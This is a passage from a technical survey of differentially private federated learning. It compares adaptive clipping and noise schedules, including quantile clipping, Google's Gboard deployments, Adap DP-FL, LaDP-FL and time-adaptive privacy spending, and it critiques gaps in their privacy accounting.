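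$$\frac{1}{2z^2} = \frac{1}{2z_\Delta^2} + \frac{1}{8\sigma_b^2} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad z_\Delta = \left(\frac{1}{z^2} - \frac{1}{(2\sigma_b)^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

Andrew and colleagues recommend $\sigma_b = m/20$, which puts the estimated share within 10 percentage points of the true one about 95% of the time. In the worked step above, an error of up to 10 points would put the new C between 0.90 and 0.94 instead of at 0.92. With 100 clients and z = 1, $\sigma_b$ is 5 and $z_\Delta$ is 1.005, so the updates get 0.5% more noise.

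The cost depends heavily on the size of the cohort. At z = 1, the recommended setting gives these figures:

| Cohort size m | Noise on the count, $\sigma_b$ | Count's share of the round's charge | Extra noise on the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 100% | Impossible |
| 20 | 1 | 25% | 15% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 4% | 2% |
| 100 | 5 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A consortium of twenty hospitals could add more noise to the count instead. With $\sigma_b = 5$, the extra noise on the updates falls back to 0.5%, but the estimated share is typically off by 25 percentage points. That moves C about 5% too far up or down each round, which training can probably tolerate.

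The server computes each new C from results that are already private, and every client in a round uses the same C. This avoids the leak that occurs when clients scale noise to their own updates.

### Five quantiles against five fixed thresholds

Andrew and colleagues tested the rule on six public tasks, with 100 clients per round. The tasks were classifying photographs (CIFAR-100), recognising handwritten characters and reconstructing them from a compressed form (both EMNIST), predicting text in Shakespeare's plays, and predicting the next word and the topic tags of posts on Stack Overflow, a programming forum. For each task they compared clipping at the 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 quantiles with clipping at five fixed thresholds, using noise multipliers of 0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.

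To give the fixed thresholds a fair chance, they first ran adaptive clipping without noise to see how long the updates were, and spaced the five values across that range. Every run, fixed or adaptive, used the best of five server learning rates. They then took the highest noise level at which each task still came within 5% of its result without noise. At that level, they compared clipping to the median with the fixed threshold that had done best on validation data. The scores below are percentages on test data, except for reconstruction, which is scored by error, so lower is better.

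| Task | Update lengths | Noise multiplier z | Best fixed C | Score, median clipping | Score, best fixed C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.75–2.2 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Character recognition | 0.28–0.85 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| Character reconstruction | 0.22–0.95 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Shakespeare | 0.25–3.6 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 56.4 | 56.3 |
| Next word, Stack Overflow | 0.30–1.6 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
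| Tags, Stack Overflow | 16–135 | 0.01 | 16.0 | 51.5 | 56.1 |

Median clipping matched or slightly beat the best fixed threshold on five tasks and was 4.6 points worse on the sixth. It removed the need to search for C, which is useful because a fixed threshold that works well on one task can work very badly on another. But it barely improved accuracy, even though it could adjust as the length of the updates changed, so these results give little support to the idea that the threshold has to change during training.

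The tag task needs very aggressive clipping. A fixed threshold of C = 16 scored 55.1 on validation data, and the next larger value, 27.3, scored 51.8, so a team that missed the best fixed value by a factor of 1.7 would have lost most of its advantage. On both Stack Overflow tasks, the best fixed threshold was the smallest of the five, so a smaller one might have done better, and fixed clipping may be slightly stronger than the table suggests.

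None of these runs provided useful privacy. At z = 0.01, the privacy charge is 5,000 per round. Andrew and colleagues argued that multiplying the noise and the number of clients per round by the same factor leaves the noise in the average unchanged, so it should not hurt training. They calculated that a Stack Overflow model would need z = 0.855 and 8,550 clients per round, drawn from a million, to reach ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

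### The quantile is a setting too

The median may not be a safe default. In experiments on heavy-tailed data, where a few values are far larger than the rest, *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) reports that the best quantile varied widely between datasets and that no single one worked well in general. The quantile then needs tuning instead of the clipping threshold. Andrew and colleagues point out that this is easier, because quantiles run only from 0 to 1 and five values covered all their tasks.

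A fixed quantile can also leave a permanent error. Suppose that at the best model, three clients have updates of +1 and one has an update of −3. These cancel, so training without clipping would stop there. The median length is 1, so median clipping turns the −3 into −1, and the average becomes +0.5. The server therefore moves the model away from the best point, and longer training doesn't fix this. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a formal example of this bias and proves that a suitable schedule of quantiles and step sizes controls it. Choosing that schedule requires some of the tuning that the method was meant to remove.

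In *DP-LAC* (2026), Mehmood, Xu and colleagues at Samsung got poor results with quantile clipping when they fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, on text classification with 1,000 simulated clients. With default settings, quantile clipping scored below a fixed C of 8 in all seven comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. They then tuned each method and cut its privacy budget to ε/3, because a search over settings can as much as triple the privacy loss. Quantile clipping fell up to 21 points behind the tuned fixed threshold. They think it suffered because nobody had tuned its starting value. In the comparison with default settings, its threshold started at 8, while its inventors advise starting low.

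Their own rule, DP-LAC, picks a starting threshold from a noisy histogram of the clients' preferred values, then shrinks it whenever the model's error on public data falls. It scored about 4 points above the best competitor on average. But the public data came from the same benchmark as the training data, and few operators have public data that matches their training data so closely. A variant that measures the error privately on the clients did worse than the tuned fixed threshold in four of the seven comparisons.

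### Gboard

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's use of the method in its keyboard. The models, which have 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, suggest the next word, complete phrases and rank candidate words while the user types.

Phones can train only while they are charging, idle and on an unmetered network, so the server cannot draw a uniform random sample of them. The privacy analysis therefore cannot use the much stronger guarantee that random sampling gives. Google instead uses DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader). The server builds a running total of all updates from blocks of rounds and adds separate noise to each block. The total after seven rounds, for example, combines blocks of four, two and one rounds, so it contains three portions of noise instead of seven.

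Each phone's update enters one block of every size. The German next-word model trained for 930 rounds, which allows ten block sizes, and used z = 7, so one participation adds roughly 10 × 1/(2 × 7²) ≈ 0.1 to ρ. Each phone took part at most four times, and blocks long enough to contain the same phone twice add more, which brought the total to 0.48. A timer on the phone enforces the limit by making it wait one to six days before it can join again.

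Quantile clipping doesn't fit this scheme directly, because a block may span hundreds of rounds and its noise has to match a single value of C. Xu and colleagues have the server update its estimate of the median every round but apply it only when starting a new set of blocks, at rounds 128, 1,152, 2,176 and so on. These restarts complicate the accounting, and the count used to estimate the median adds a little noise.

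A fixed threshold gave equal or slightly better models than adaptive clipping and was more robust with large cohorts. In one run for German, adaptive clipping made no progress in the first 1,000 rounds. Xu and colleagues do not explain why, but the restart schedule may have contributed, since a bad threshold adopted at round 128 stays in force for the next 1,024 rounds. In a British English run that started from a deliberately small C, adaptive clipping caught up with the fixed threshold. The estimated median stabilized, and the team concluded that it could fix C at 5.

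Xu and colleagues therefore advise teams that already know the learning rates to try adaptive clipping without manual tuning. If that fails, or the team wants a better model, they recommend running a few small experiments with adaptive clipping, then training the final model with the learning rate and estimated threshold from those experiments held fixed. For the keyboard, the experiments used cohorts of 500 phones and the final runs used 6,500. The best values were much the same for every language, so even this tuning seemed unnecessary. The published guarantees leave out the privacy loss from the small experiments.

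Moving from 500 phones to 6,500 relies on the same scaling argument as Andrew and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues checked it on more than three keyboard tasks and found that training with 6,500 phones at z = 7 gave models similar to or slightly better than training with 500 at z = 0.54.

Google launched more than twenty models trained this way. In live tests in five European countries, the next-word models were 7.7% to 12.5% more accurate than older models based on counts of word sequences. In the United States, Brazil and India, they roughly matched neural models without privacy protection. Their ε ranged from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The model for Portuguese in Portugal had the weakest guarantee because only about 830,000 phones were available and each had to take part more often.

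### What large deployments do now

Since 2023 Google has strengthened its privacy guarantees mainly by changing the noise and how phones participate. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, still list both adaptive clipping and a threshold fixed from experience as options. Among the more than 30 models Google had by then, the strongest guarantee was ε = 0.994, for Portuguese in Brazil. Google achieved it by correlating noise between rounds in a better way, using cohorts of over 12,000 phones, and letting each phone participate at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

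*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) treats the clipping norm C as a fixed input and improves the noise further, letting each round's noise cancel part of the earlier noise while using little memory. For an Indonesian model, this method cut the total ρ from 0.94 to 0.20 with no loss of accuracy. Both the 0.5% of extra noise that quantile clipping requires and the accuracy it added in Andrew and colleagues' tests are tiny next to this gain. By May 2025, Google had replaced every remaining federated keyboard model with one that has a DP guarantee.

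The newest version of the system adapts the noise multiplier instead. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of updates. Only programs that Google has published in a public log can decrypt the examples, inside secure server hardware that shields the data from Google. Researchers have found weaknesses in the current generation of such hardware. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on users' control over their data rather than where the training happens.

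Because all the uploads arrive before training starts, the server can count them, spread each phone's participations as far apart as possible, and calculate the smallest z that meets the privacy target. For an English model with 11.8 million uploads, 5,000 rounds and a target ρ of 0.232, this gave z = 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54. Each phone took part at most three times instead of eight, and at least 1,822 rounds apart instead of 561. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model with ρ = 0.641. The server sets z once, from the number of uploads, without using the length of any update.

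Apple also used a fixed threshold in a system that chooses which app should handle a spoken request. Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, chose C = 0.1 by testing several values in simulations on data Apple already held centrally, which avoided repeated trials on users' phones. With ε = 2 and 10,000 simulated devices per round, the private model reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training on the same data. Apple then trained on real devices and tested the resulting model on about 15 million devices for two weeks. The assistant had to ask users which app they meant 15.6% less often, though Ji and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to more recent training data.

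## Adap DP-FL and LaDP-FL: noise set from each client's own gradients

Google's server uses a noisy count over hundreds or thousands of phones to set one clipping threshold for all of them. Ten hospitals are too few for that count, and their data may differ so much that no single threshold suits them all. Several research systems therefore give each client, or each layer of the model, its own threshold and noise level. Adap DP-FL comes closest to keeping the statistics behind these settings private. In LaDP-FL and a scheme from August 2026, the noise depends directly on unprotected data, so the claimed privacy guarantee does not follow.

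### How Adap DP-FL sets each client's threshold

*Adap DP-FL* (Fu, Chen and Han, 2022) describes a system for a few institutions that each hold many records. The system protects individual records, and each client adds its own noise because the server may try to infer private information from the models it receives. In each round, a client draws a random batch, which averaged 78 records in the experiments. It clips each record's gradient to a threshold C that it sets for itself, sums the clipped gradients, and adds noise to the sum. It then takes one training step and sends the resulting model to the server.

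Each client sets its clipping threshold by multiplying the noisy average length of its gradients in the previous round by a constant called the clipping factor. The first threshold comes from a round of training on random noise, so it reveals nothing about the client's data. Fu and colleagues argue that later thresholds cause no further privacy loss because they are computed from results that are already private. Whether this is right depends on how the client computes the average length, and the published formula can be read in two ways.

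On the first reading, the client averages the lengths of the clipped gradients and adds noise to that average. This is an additional query on private data. One record can change the sum of the lengths by up to C, and the noise has standard deviation zC, so the query uses as much of the privacy budget as releasing the gradient itself. The privacy proof leaves it out, and counting it would raise an ε of 2 to almost 3. Adding noise with standard deviation 10C to the sum instead would use a ρ of only 0.005 per round before sampling, and the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only 13% of C.

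On the second reading, the client uses the length of the noisy gradient it has already computed for release. This uses no extra privacy budget, but the length comes mostly from the noise. The two fully connected layers of the network in the experiments have about 16,700 weights, so at z = 1.1 the noise on them has a norm of about 1.8C. With a clipping factor of 1, which Fu and colleagues used on one dataset, the threshold would nearly double every round.

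On the other dataset, the clipping factor was 0.01, and neither reading of the formula works. The gradients in the formula are already clipped to the previous threshold, so under either reading the new threshold would shrink at least tenfold each round until training stopped. The software must have computed something other than the printed formula, and the proof does not cover that computation.

### When the noise falls

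The noise multiplier z is the same for all clients and falls as the model improves. After each round, the server measures the model's error on a validation set. If the error has fallen three times in a row, the server multiplies z by a decay factor just below 1. Fu and colleagues reason that gradients are large early in training, so noise does little harm then, but later the gradients shrink and the same noise keeps the model from converging. They wait for three falls so that a chance fluctuation does not lower z too early and waste privacy budget.

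With the decay factor of 0.9999 used for handwritten digits, each reduction is so small that lowering z from 6 to 3.03 takes about 6,800 of them. Training therefore needs many thousands of rounds, which connected hospitals could manage more easily than phones.

Using the validation error does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the validation images come from outside the clients' data. Fu and colleagues do not state their source. They divided all 60,000 training images among the clients, which leaves only the 10,000 test images. If the server used those, the guarantee holds, but the test scores benefit from some tuning on the test set. If it used clients' images, the trigger depends on unprotected data.

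The accounting otherwise follows the standard method. Each client adds up the Rényi privacy loss of its rounds, using each round's z and a sampling rate of 78 in 6,000, and converts the total to ε. It stops before uploading if ε exceeds the budget. This procedure remains valid when z depends on earlier noisy results. The printed theorem omits a logarithm. Without it, ε would pass 100 during the run on digits, so the software presumably included it.

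### A gain of about one point

Fu and colleagues tested the system on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), with ten clients that each held only a few of the ten classes. They fixed the clipping threshold at 1 when comparing noise levels. The accuracies below are percentages at ε = 2.

| Setting | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest constant noise | 92.87 (z = 3) | 77.28 (z = 2) |
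| Middle constant noise | 92.86 (z = 4) | 77.03 (z = 3) |
| Highest constant noise | 92.34 (z = 6) | 75.14 (z = 4) |
| Falling noise | 93.56 (z from 6 to 3.03) | 78.48 (z from 4 to 2.11) |
| Falling noise and adaptive threshold | 94.15 | 79.56 |

Falling noise beat the best constant setting by 0.7 points on MNIST and 1.2 on FashionMNIST. Fu and colleagues report averages without saying how many runs they averaged or how much the runs varied. In *Rethinking Layer-wise Gaussian Noise Injection*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained private federated models on the same two datasets and report spreads of 0.43 and 0.48 points for ordinary noise. If these are standard deviations, two single runs with identical settings would typically differ by 0.6 or 0.7 points. The gain on MNIST is about that size, and the gain on FashionMNIST is nearly twice as large. This comparison is rough because Tan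 and colleagues used 500 clients and protected whole clients instead of records.

The fixed settings also had little chance to do well. On FashionMNIST, the lowest of the three constant noise levels worked best, so an even lower one might have done better. The adaptive threshold was compared with only one fixed value, C = 1, while its own clipping factor differed a hundredfold between the two datasets, which suggests that the factor was tuned.

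*Differentially Private Federated Learning With an Adaptive Noise Mechanism* (Xue, Xue and colleagues, 2023) later compared six schemes under stricter privacy budgets. Adap DP-FL came last, with 52.87% at ε = 0.3 and 71.25% at ε = 0.5, while the paper's own scheme scored 87.26% and 93.70%. The paper does not report the clipping and decay factors it used for Adap DP-FL.

Their own scheme has a worse privacy problem. It makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's value after local training, so a weight near zero gets almost no noise. The client also reads that value without privacy protection. The reported accuracies are hard to reconcile with their formula, which at their settings gives each weight noise at least 28 times its size. Averaging over 50 clients would reduce this only to about four times.

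### Dividing the noise between layers

Most adaptive schemes since Adap DP-FL have varied the noise by layer. The layers of a network differ widely in size and in how far they move during training. A client can clip each layer j to its own threshold $s_j$ and add noise of standard deviation $\sigma_j$ to it. The charges of the layers add up:

$$\rho = \sum_j \frac{s_j^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

Any thresholds and noise levels with the same total ρ give the same guarantee, as long as they depend only on public information such as layer sizes.

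Tan and colleagues divide a fixed ρ among the layers by minimising the sum of $d_j\sigma_j^2/s_j^2$, where $d_j$ is the number of weights in layer $j$ and $d_j\sigma_j^2$ is the squared norm of the noise on that layer. The solution gives each layer a share of ρ proportional to $\sqrt{d_j}$. A larger layer gets more of the budget because its noise is spread over more weights, but it gets less budget per weight.

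Take a network with one layer of 100 weights and one of 10,000, each clipped to a norm of 1, and a total ρ of 0.5:

| How to divide ρ | Share of the small layer | Noise norm, small layer | Noise norm, large layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 50% | 14 | 141 |
| In proportion to size | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of size | 9% | 33 | 105 |

Ordinary noise gives the same result as the first row if the client clips the whole update to √2, its maximum norm under the two layer thresholds. The square-root rule reduces the norm of the total noise from 142 to 110. It does this by more than doubling the noise on the small layer, so it helps only if the large layer matters enough.

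In the federated experiments it did not help by itself. Tan and colleagues tried it with equal thresholds for all layers, and with thresholds proportional to the median gradient norm in each layer:

| Method, at ε = 3 | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, same noise everywhere | 95.20 ± 0.43 | 77.89 ± 0.48 |
| Equal layer thresholds, square-root rule | 94.86 ± 0.53 | 77.16 ± 0.86 |
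| Median-based layer thresholds, square-root rule | 95.42 ± 0.44 | 78.95 ± 0.57 |

With equal thresholds, dividing the noise by layer did slightly worse than ordinary noise. It did better only with median-based thresholds computed from private gradients, and Tan and colleagues say that this version has no formal privacy guarantee. The median-based thresholds add up to the overall limit, while the squares of the equal thresholds add up to the square of that limit, so the median-based version clips harder and adds less noise. Part of its lead may come from this difference and not from fitting the thresholds to the layers.

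### What LaDP-FL reads

LaDP-FL, by Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, aims to protect clients from one another and chooses noise layer by layer from what local training did to the model. After local training, a client handles each layer in three steps:

1. It computes the norm of the layer's weights. If this falls below a preset limit, the client sends the layer without any noise.
2. Otherwise it converts the layer's local weights, and the same layer of the global model, into probabilities. It then computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ. It caps the result at a constant B and calls it $P_j$.
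3. It adds noise to every weight in the layer, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_j = \frac{c\,\Delta}{\varepsilon P_j}, \qquad \Delta = 2\eta E G$$

Here Δ is the formal sensitivity, η the learning rate, E the number of passes over the data and G the clipping threshold for gradients. The proof requires the constant c to be large enough relative to B.

A layer that stays close to the global model gets the most noise. Li and colleagues reason that an attacker who sees the global model can guess such a layer well. But every client already has the global model, so a layer that has not moved from it contains nothing from the client's data to protect. A layer that has moved a long way carries the most information about the client, yet it gets the least noise. A client with unusual data would therefore tend to get the weakest protection.

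The client computes $P_j$ from private weights without adding noise, and the size of the noise in its upload reveals $P_j$. For a layer with 36,864 weights, an example that Li and colleagues use, anyone who sees the upload and knows roughly how far the weights can move can estimate the noise level to within about 0.4% and use it to estimate $P_j$. Other clients see only an average of ten uploads, which makes $P_j$ harder to estimate but doesn't guarantee privacy. The proof treats the noise level as fixed, so it leaves out the privacy loss from $P_j$.

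The layers sent without noise are a bigger problem. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can learn little from small weights. But a layer with small weights can still have a revealing update, and no finite ε holds for a value that the client sends exactly. The choice of which layers to leave without noise also depends on private data.

Each stated budget covers only one round. With 400 rounds and a tenth of the clients in each, a client takes part about 40 times. Adding up the budgets at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.02 per round gives a total ε of 20 and a total δ of 0.8. A δ of 0.02 is weak even for one round, because a system that published each record in full with a 2% chance would satisfy it.

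### What LaDP-FL gained

Li and colleagues report accuracy gains of 25.18% over Dynamic Privacy Allocation LDP and 6.1% over AdapLDP, both adaptive methods. These are relative gains, averaged over two networks, two image datasets and four privacy budgets. The average absolute gains are 8.0 and 2.3 percentage points. For example, at ε = 0.2, a small network on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) reached 15.69% accuracy with their method and 7.73% with Dynamic Privacy Allocation LDP, a relative gain of 103%.

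The lead over AdapLDP is uncertain even on the paper's own test. The p-values for the four combinations of network and dataset were 0.042, 0.053, 0.080 and 0.127, so only one was significant at the usual 5% level. Li and colleagues computed them from the last five rounds of training. Successive rounds resemble each other, so they are a poor guide to how much separate runs would differ.

The noise in the experiments also seems far smaller than the theorem requires. With the published settings (η = 0.1, E = 2, G = 20), Δ is 8, so at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.02 the theorem requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 24 on every weight of a protected layer. For the layer with 36,864 weights, one client's noise in one round would have a norm of about 4,700. Li and colleagues report a total of 51,658 for all layers over the whole run, but that one layer would reach this total in 11 rounds. ResNet-18,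 a standard image network, also reached 90.06% on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) in this setting, though it could hardly have learned anything with noise of the required size on its weights.

The formula also cannot explain the savings in noise. Since $P_j$ is at most B, the KL divergence can only raise the noise above the theorem's minimum. The 69% reduction that Li and colleagues report against uniform noise must come from a smaller constant or from layers without noise. They also found that switching off the KL estimate lowered accuracy, by 16% at ε = 0.2. Under the formula, accuracy should not drop if switching off the estimate lowers the noise to the minimum.

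LaDP-FL's protection was tested directly with an attack in which one client trained an image generator against the global model to recreate a class of pictures that only other clients held. The score was the distance between the generated and real pictures, so a higher score means better protection. On CIFAR-10 it was 53 without noise, 111 with uniform noise and 121 with LaDP-FL. This shows some resistance to one attack, but the attacker did not use the noise levels or the unprotected layers.

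*Privacy-Preserving Rényi Layer-wise Budget Allocation against Gradient Leakage for Federated Learning* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes FedMSBA, which also divides the privacy budget by layer. It uses Rényi accounting and a modified sensitivity, and it improved accuracy by about 2%. If that sensitivity depends on a client's own gradients without protection, the guarantee has the same gap as LaDP-FL's. Shi and colleagues also report that performance hardly changed with ε and δ. They present this as a strength, but a smaller ε requires more noise when training is otherwise the same. The stable accuracy therefore suggests that the noise either was too small to matter across the range they tried or was not scaled to the budget.

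### Two schemes from 2026

FedDimDP, from *An Adaptive Differentially Private Federated Learning Framework* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), returns to one threshold for all clients. The server sets the next round's threshold to the median norm of the clients' uploaded updates, subject to a minimum. Clients add noise during local training, before uploading, so measuring these norms causes no further privacy loss if the noise is adequate. Unlike Google's method, FedDimDP needs no extra query.

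Other parts of the system break the privacy guarantee. Each client also sends the server its model's score on local validation data, without noise, and the server uses the score to weight the client's update. The clients clip the gradient of a whole batch to norm C and add noise of standard deviation zC, but one record can reverse that gradient and change it by up to 2C, so the effective noise multiplier is only z/2. Wang and colleagues mention a budget of ε = 8 but don't add up the privacy loss over successive steps, and a client with 5,000 images takes 78 steps per round at their batch size.

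The threshold rule also has a feedback problem, because the uploaded norms include the noise. Suppose the model has 100,000 weights and z is 0.6. At the paper's learning rate of 0.01, the noise from 78 steps would give the update a norm of about 17C even if the data contributed nothing. The next threshold would then be 17 times larger, and so would the noise. The paper's models trained well, reaching 81.1% on CIFAR-10, so the noise was presumably much smaller than the formula implies.

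Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of adaptive clipping, which few papers do. Replacing it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.9 on a dataset of house numbers and 0.2 on a third set of photographs. Removing the reweighting of clients lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, and removing a module that shrinks the network's internal features lowered it by 3.4 to 8.0, so adaptive clipping was the least important of the three components. The paper does not report how much accuracy varied between runs.

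*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* (Wei, Jammine and Nait-Abdesselam, 2026) combines per-layer clipping thresholds with secure aggregation. In each round, each client computes every record's gradient norm in each layer and sets the layer's threshold to the median norm. It clips the gradients to these thresholds and adds noise proportional to them. Each client then splits its noisy update into shares for several intermediate servers.

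The client never adds noise to the medians. Wei and colleagues state that the guarantee holds "conditioned on" the threshold, which means it assumes that the data did not influence the threshold. But the median depends on the data, and so does the noise level. If the model fits more than half of a client's records perfectly, the median is zero and the client adds no noise, even if the model fits another record badly. Secure aggregation makes one client's noise harder to measure, but it does not provide the local DP guarantee that the paper claims.

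The experiment's task was to learn the rule $y = x_1 + x_2 + 1$ from 10,000 artificial points with no random error, using a model with three weights. This model can fit every point exactly, so the gradients, the thresholds and the noise all shrink towards zero. The adaptive scheme reached a test error of 0.00007, compared with 0.0055 for a fixed threshold, and needed 1,135 rounds instead of 1,218. Real data contain errors that no model can fit, so the noise would stop shrinking much earlier.

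Wei and colleagues also report that the adaptive scheme reaches their accuracy target at ε = 0.1, where the fixed one needs 0.4. These budgets cover one layer in one round. Over 1,135 rounds, the adaptive scheme's loss for one layer adds up to more than 113, or about 22 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if the client converts each round's loss to ρ before adding them up. Either total would hold only if the thresholds were fixed in advance.

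A client could choose its layer thresholds privately with a modest increase in privacy loss. It could start with a public threshold for each layer and adjust it each round using a noisy count of the records in the batch whose gradients fall within it, much as Google's server counts phones. In a batch of 78, noise of standard deviation 3.9 on each count would add about 0.008 to ρ, or 0.08 for ten layers. At z = 1 the gradient contributes 0.5, so ten private thresholds would raise the total by about 16%, before any reduction from sampling. Keeping ρ the same would require more noise, and layer-wise clipping would have to improve accuracy by more than that noise reduced it. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, even thresholds from unprotected data improved accuracy over ordinary noise by only 0.2 points on MNIST and 1.1 on FashionMNIST.

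## Saving privacy budget for later training rounds

LaDP-FL and similar schemes lose their privacy guarantee because they set the noise based on private data. A schedule that depends only on the round number avoids this problem and uses no extra privacy budget, but it still has to divide the budget among the rounds. Schedules usually spend the same amount in each round, but several research groups have argued for spending less early and more later.

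### From rules of thumb to a theory

Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) reported in *Differentially Private Federated Learning* that varying the privacy protection during training produced better models. Researchers who trained on centrally stored data had not seen this benefit before.

For such central training, *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compared several schedules for reducing the noise over time. They reasoned that a model close to its final state needs more precise gradients, much as engineers lower the learning rate towards the end of training. In their tests on handwritten digits, the baseline used a constant z = 8 for 100 epochs, or passes over the data. Each image appears once per epoch, so the total privacy loss ρ is 100 × 1/(2 × 8²) = 0.78. The other schedules started at z = 10 and lowered it until they had used the same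 budget. Four followed a preset formula, and a fifth lowered z whenever accuracy on a validation set stopped improving.

The schedules that gradually lowered the noise reached 92.9% to 93.2% accuracy on test images, compared with 91.9% for the baseline. Less noise uses more of the privacy budget per epoch, so they ran out of budget after 31 to 71 epochs. Constant noise over the same shorter runs reached 92.5% to 92.9%, so at least half of the gain came from training for fewer epochs. Lowering the noise gradually added only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

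Hong, Wang and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent*, explained why late noise does more harm. They studied error functions whose gradient stays steep until the error is close to its minimum. Without noise, each training step on such a function multiplies the remaining error by at most a factor γ below 1. The error that noise has caused shrinks in the same way, so later steps partly repair the damage from early noise. After T steps, the final error as a share of the initial error is at most

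$$\gamma^T + K\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,T-t} z_t^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noise multiplier in step t. The constant K grows with the number of weights and shrinks with the square of the number of records. If γ = 0.95, noise from 50 steps before the end counts only 8% as much as noise from the last step.

For a fixed total ρ, the bound is lowest when each step's share of ρ is proportional to the square root of its weight in the sum. In the example, the step 50 before the end should get 28% of the last step's share. When each schedule uses its best number of steps, falling noise improves the bound by a factor that grows as the logarithm of the number of records. Momentum, which averages each gradient with earlier ones, spreads out the effect of late noise, so falling noise helps less. In short runs with momentum, the bound is lowest when the noise rises.

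Hong and colleagues tested the idea on small samples of handwritten digits at ε = 4. They fitted an exponential schedule on random synthetic data, which used no privacy budget, and the schedule beat constant noise. They did not count the privacy budget used by their search for the number of steps.

### Saving by skipping early rounds

Kiani, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending*, applied uneven privacy spending across training rounds to federated learning with client-level guarantees. They argue that a network first learns coarse features, which tolerate noise, and later learns fine features, which do not. Clients save privacy budget by taking part less often in early rounds. Each client has its own ε, an idea from earlier work on individual privacy budgets.

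Selecting a client less often lowers its privacy charge, roughly in proportion to the square of the selection probability when the noise is moderate. Before training starts, the server calculates each client's settings round by round:

1. It takes the budget that the client has left and divides it evenly among the remaining rounds.
2. It finds the noise multiplier z that would spend exactly this share if it selected the client with the normal probability q, which was 0.9 in the experiments.
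3. In a saving round, it plans to select the client with a lower probability $q_s$, such as 0.5, but keeps the same z. The round then costs only about $(q_s/q)^2$ of its share.
4. It subtracts the actual cost from the budget and moves to the next round, where the savings raise every remaining share.
5. From a preset switch round $T_s$ onwards, it selects the client with probability q, and each round costs its full share.

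If B is the client's total budget, measured in Rényi privacy loss so that it adds up across rounds, the cost of round t is

$$s_t = \frac{B-(s_1+\dots+s_{t-1})}{T-t+1}\times\begin{cases}(q_s/q)^2 & \text{if } t<T_s\\ 1 & \text{if } t\ge T_s\end{cases}$$

With 25 rounds, a switch at round 13, q = 0.9 and $q_s$ = 0.5, the client spends 0.31 times as much privacy budget in the first round as it would under even spending. This ratio rises slowly to 0.46 in round 12, jumps to 1.58 in round 13 and stays there. The client spends 18% of its budget in the first 12 rounds and 82% in the last 13.

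The server can calculate the whole schedule in advance because it needs each client's ε, the number of rounds and the selection probabilities, but no gradients, losses or update lengths. Kiani and colleagues considered letting clients choose their selection probabilities from their updates, but rejected this because the choice could reveal private information.

The printed pseudocode differs from the formula only by subtracting values of ε, which do not add up exactly. For example, ρ = 0.5 gives ε ≤ 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but doubling ρ to 1 gives ε ≤ 7.8, not 10.6. Subtracting ε is safe, but it leaves part of the budget unused.

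When skipping rounds halves the number of clients selected, the server spreads the same total noise over half as many updates, so the noise in the average doubles. Keeping all the clients and doubling z would save about as much privacy budget and leave the same noise in the average, while averaging over more clients, which matters when their data differ. But skipping rounds saves computation and traffic.

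### Matching clients to saving rates

Clients with different privacy budgets need different values of z. The server gives clients with smaller budgets a lower clipping threshold C, so that C × z is the same for everyone. A single level of noise in the sum then meets every client's budget.

Lower thresholds distort updates more. Kiani and colleagues bound this distortion and show that, for a fixed set of saving rates, the bound is lowest when the clients with the lowest thresholds get the lowest rates. Clients with strict budgets therefore sit out more early rounds and save more for later.

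The proof assumes that a client's choice of ε is independent of its data. This assumption may fail in medicine, where people with a stigmatised illness have a reason to ask for more protection. The early model would then learn less from those people, and later rounds might not fully correct this.

The scheme assumes a trusted server and protects clients from other clients who follow the protocol but try to learn about each other. The clients split the noise as in distributed DP, and the server adds the noise shares of clients it did not select, but the scheme does not include secure aggregation.

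### Results with 100 clients

Kiani and colleagues divided FashionMNIST and MNIST among 100 clients, and Adult Income, a table of census records, among 80. They split the data so unevenly that most clients held mainly a few classes. They put 34% of the clients in a strict privacy group, 43% in a middle one and 23% in a loose one. The groups had ε = 10, 20 and 30 (10, 15 and 20 on MNIST), with δ = 10⁻⁵. They also ran a version in which every client had ε = 10. Training lasted 25 rounds, and the accuracies below are percentages averaged over three runs.

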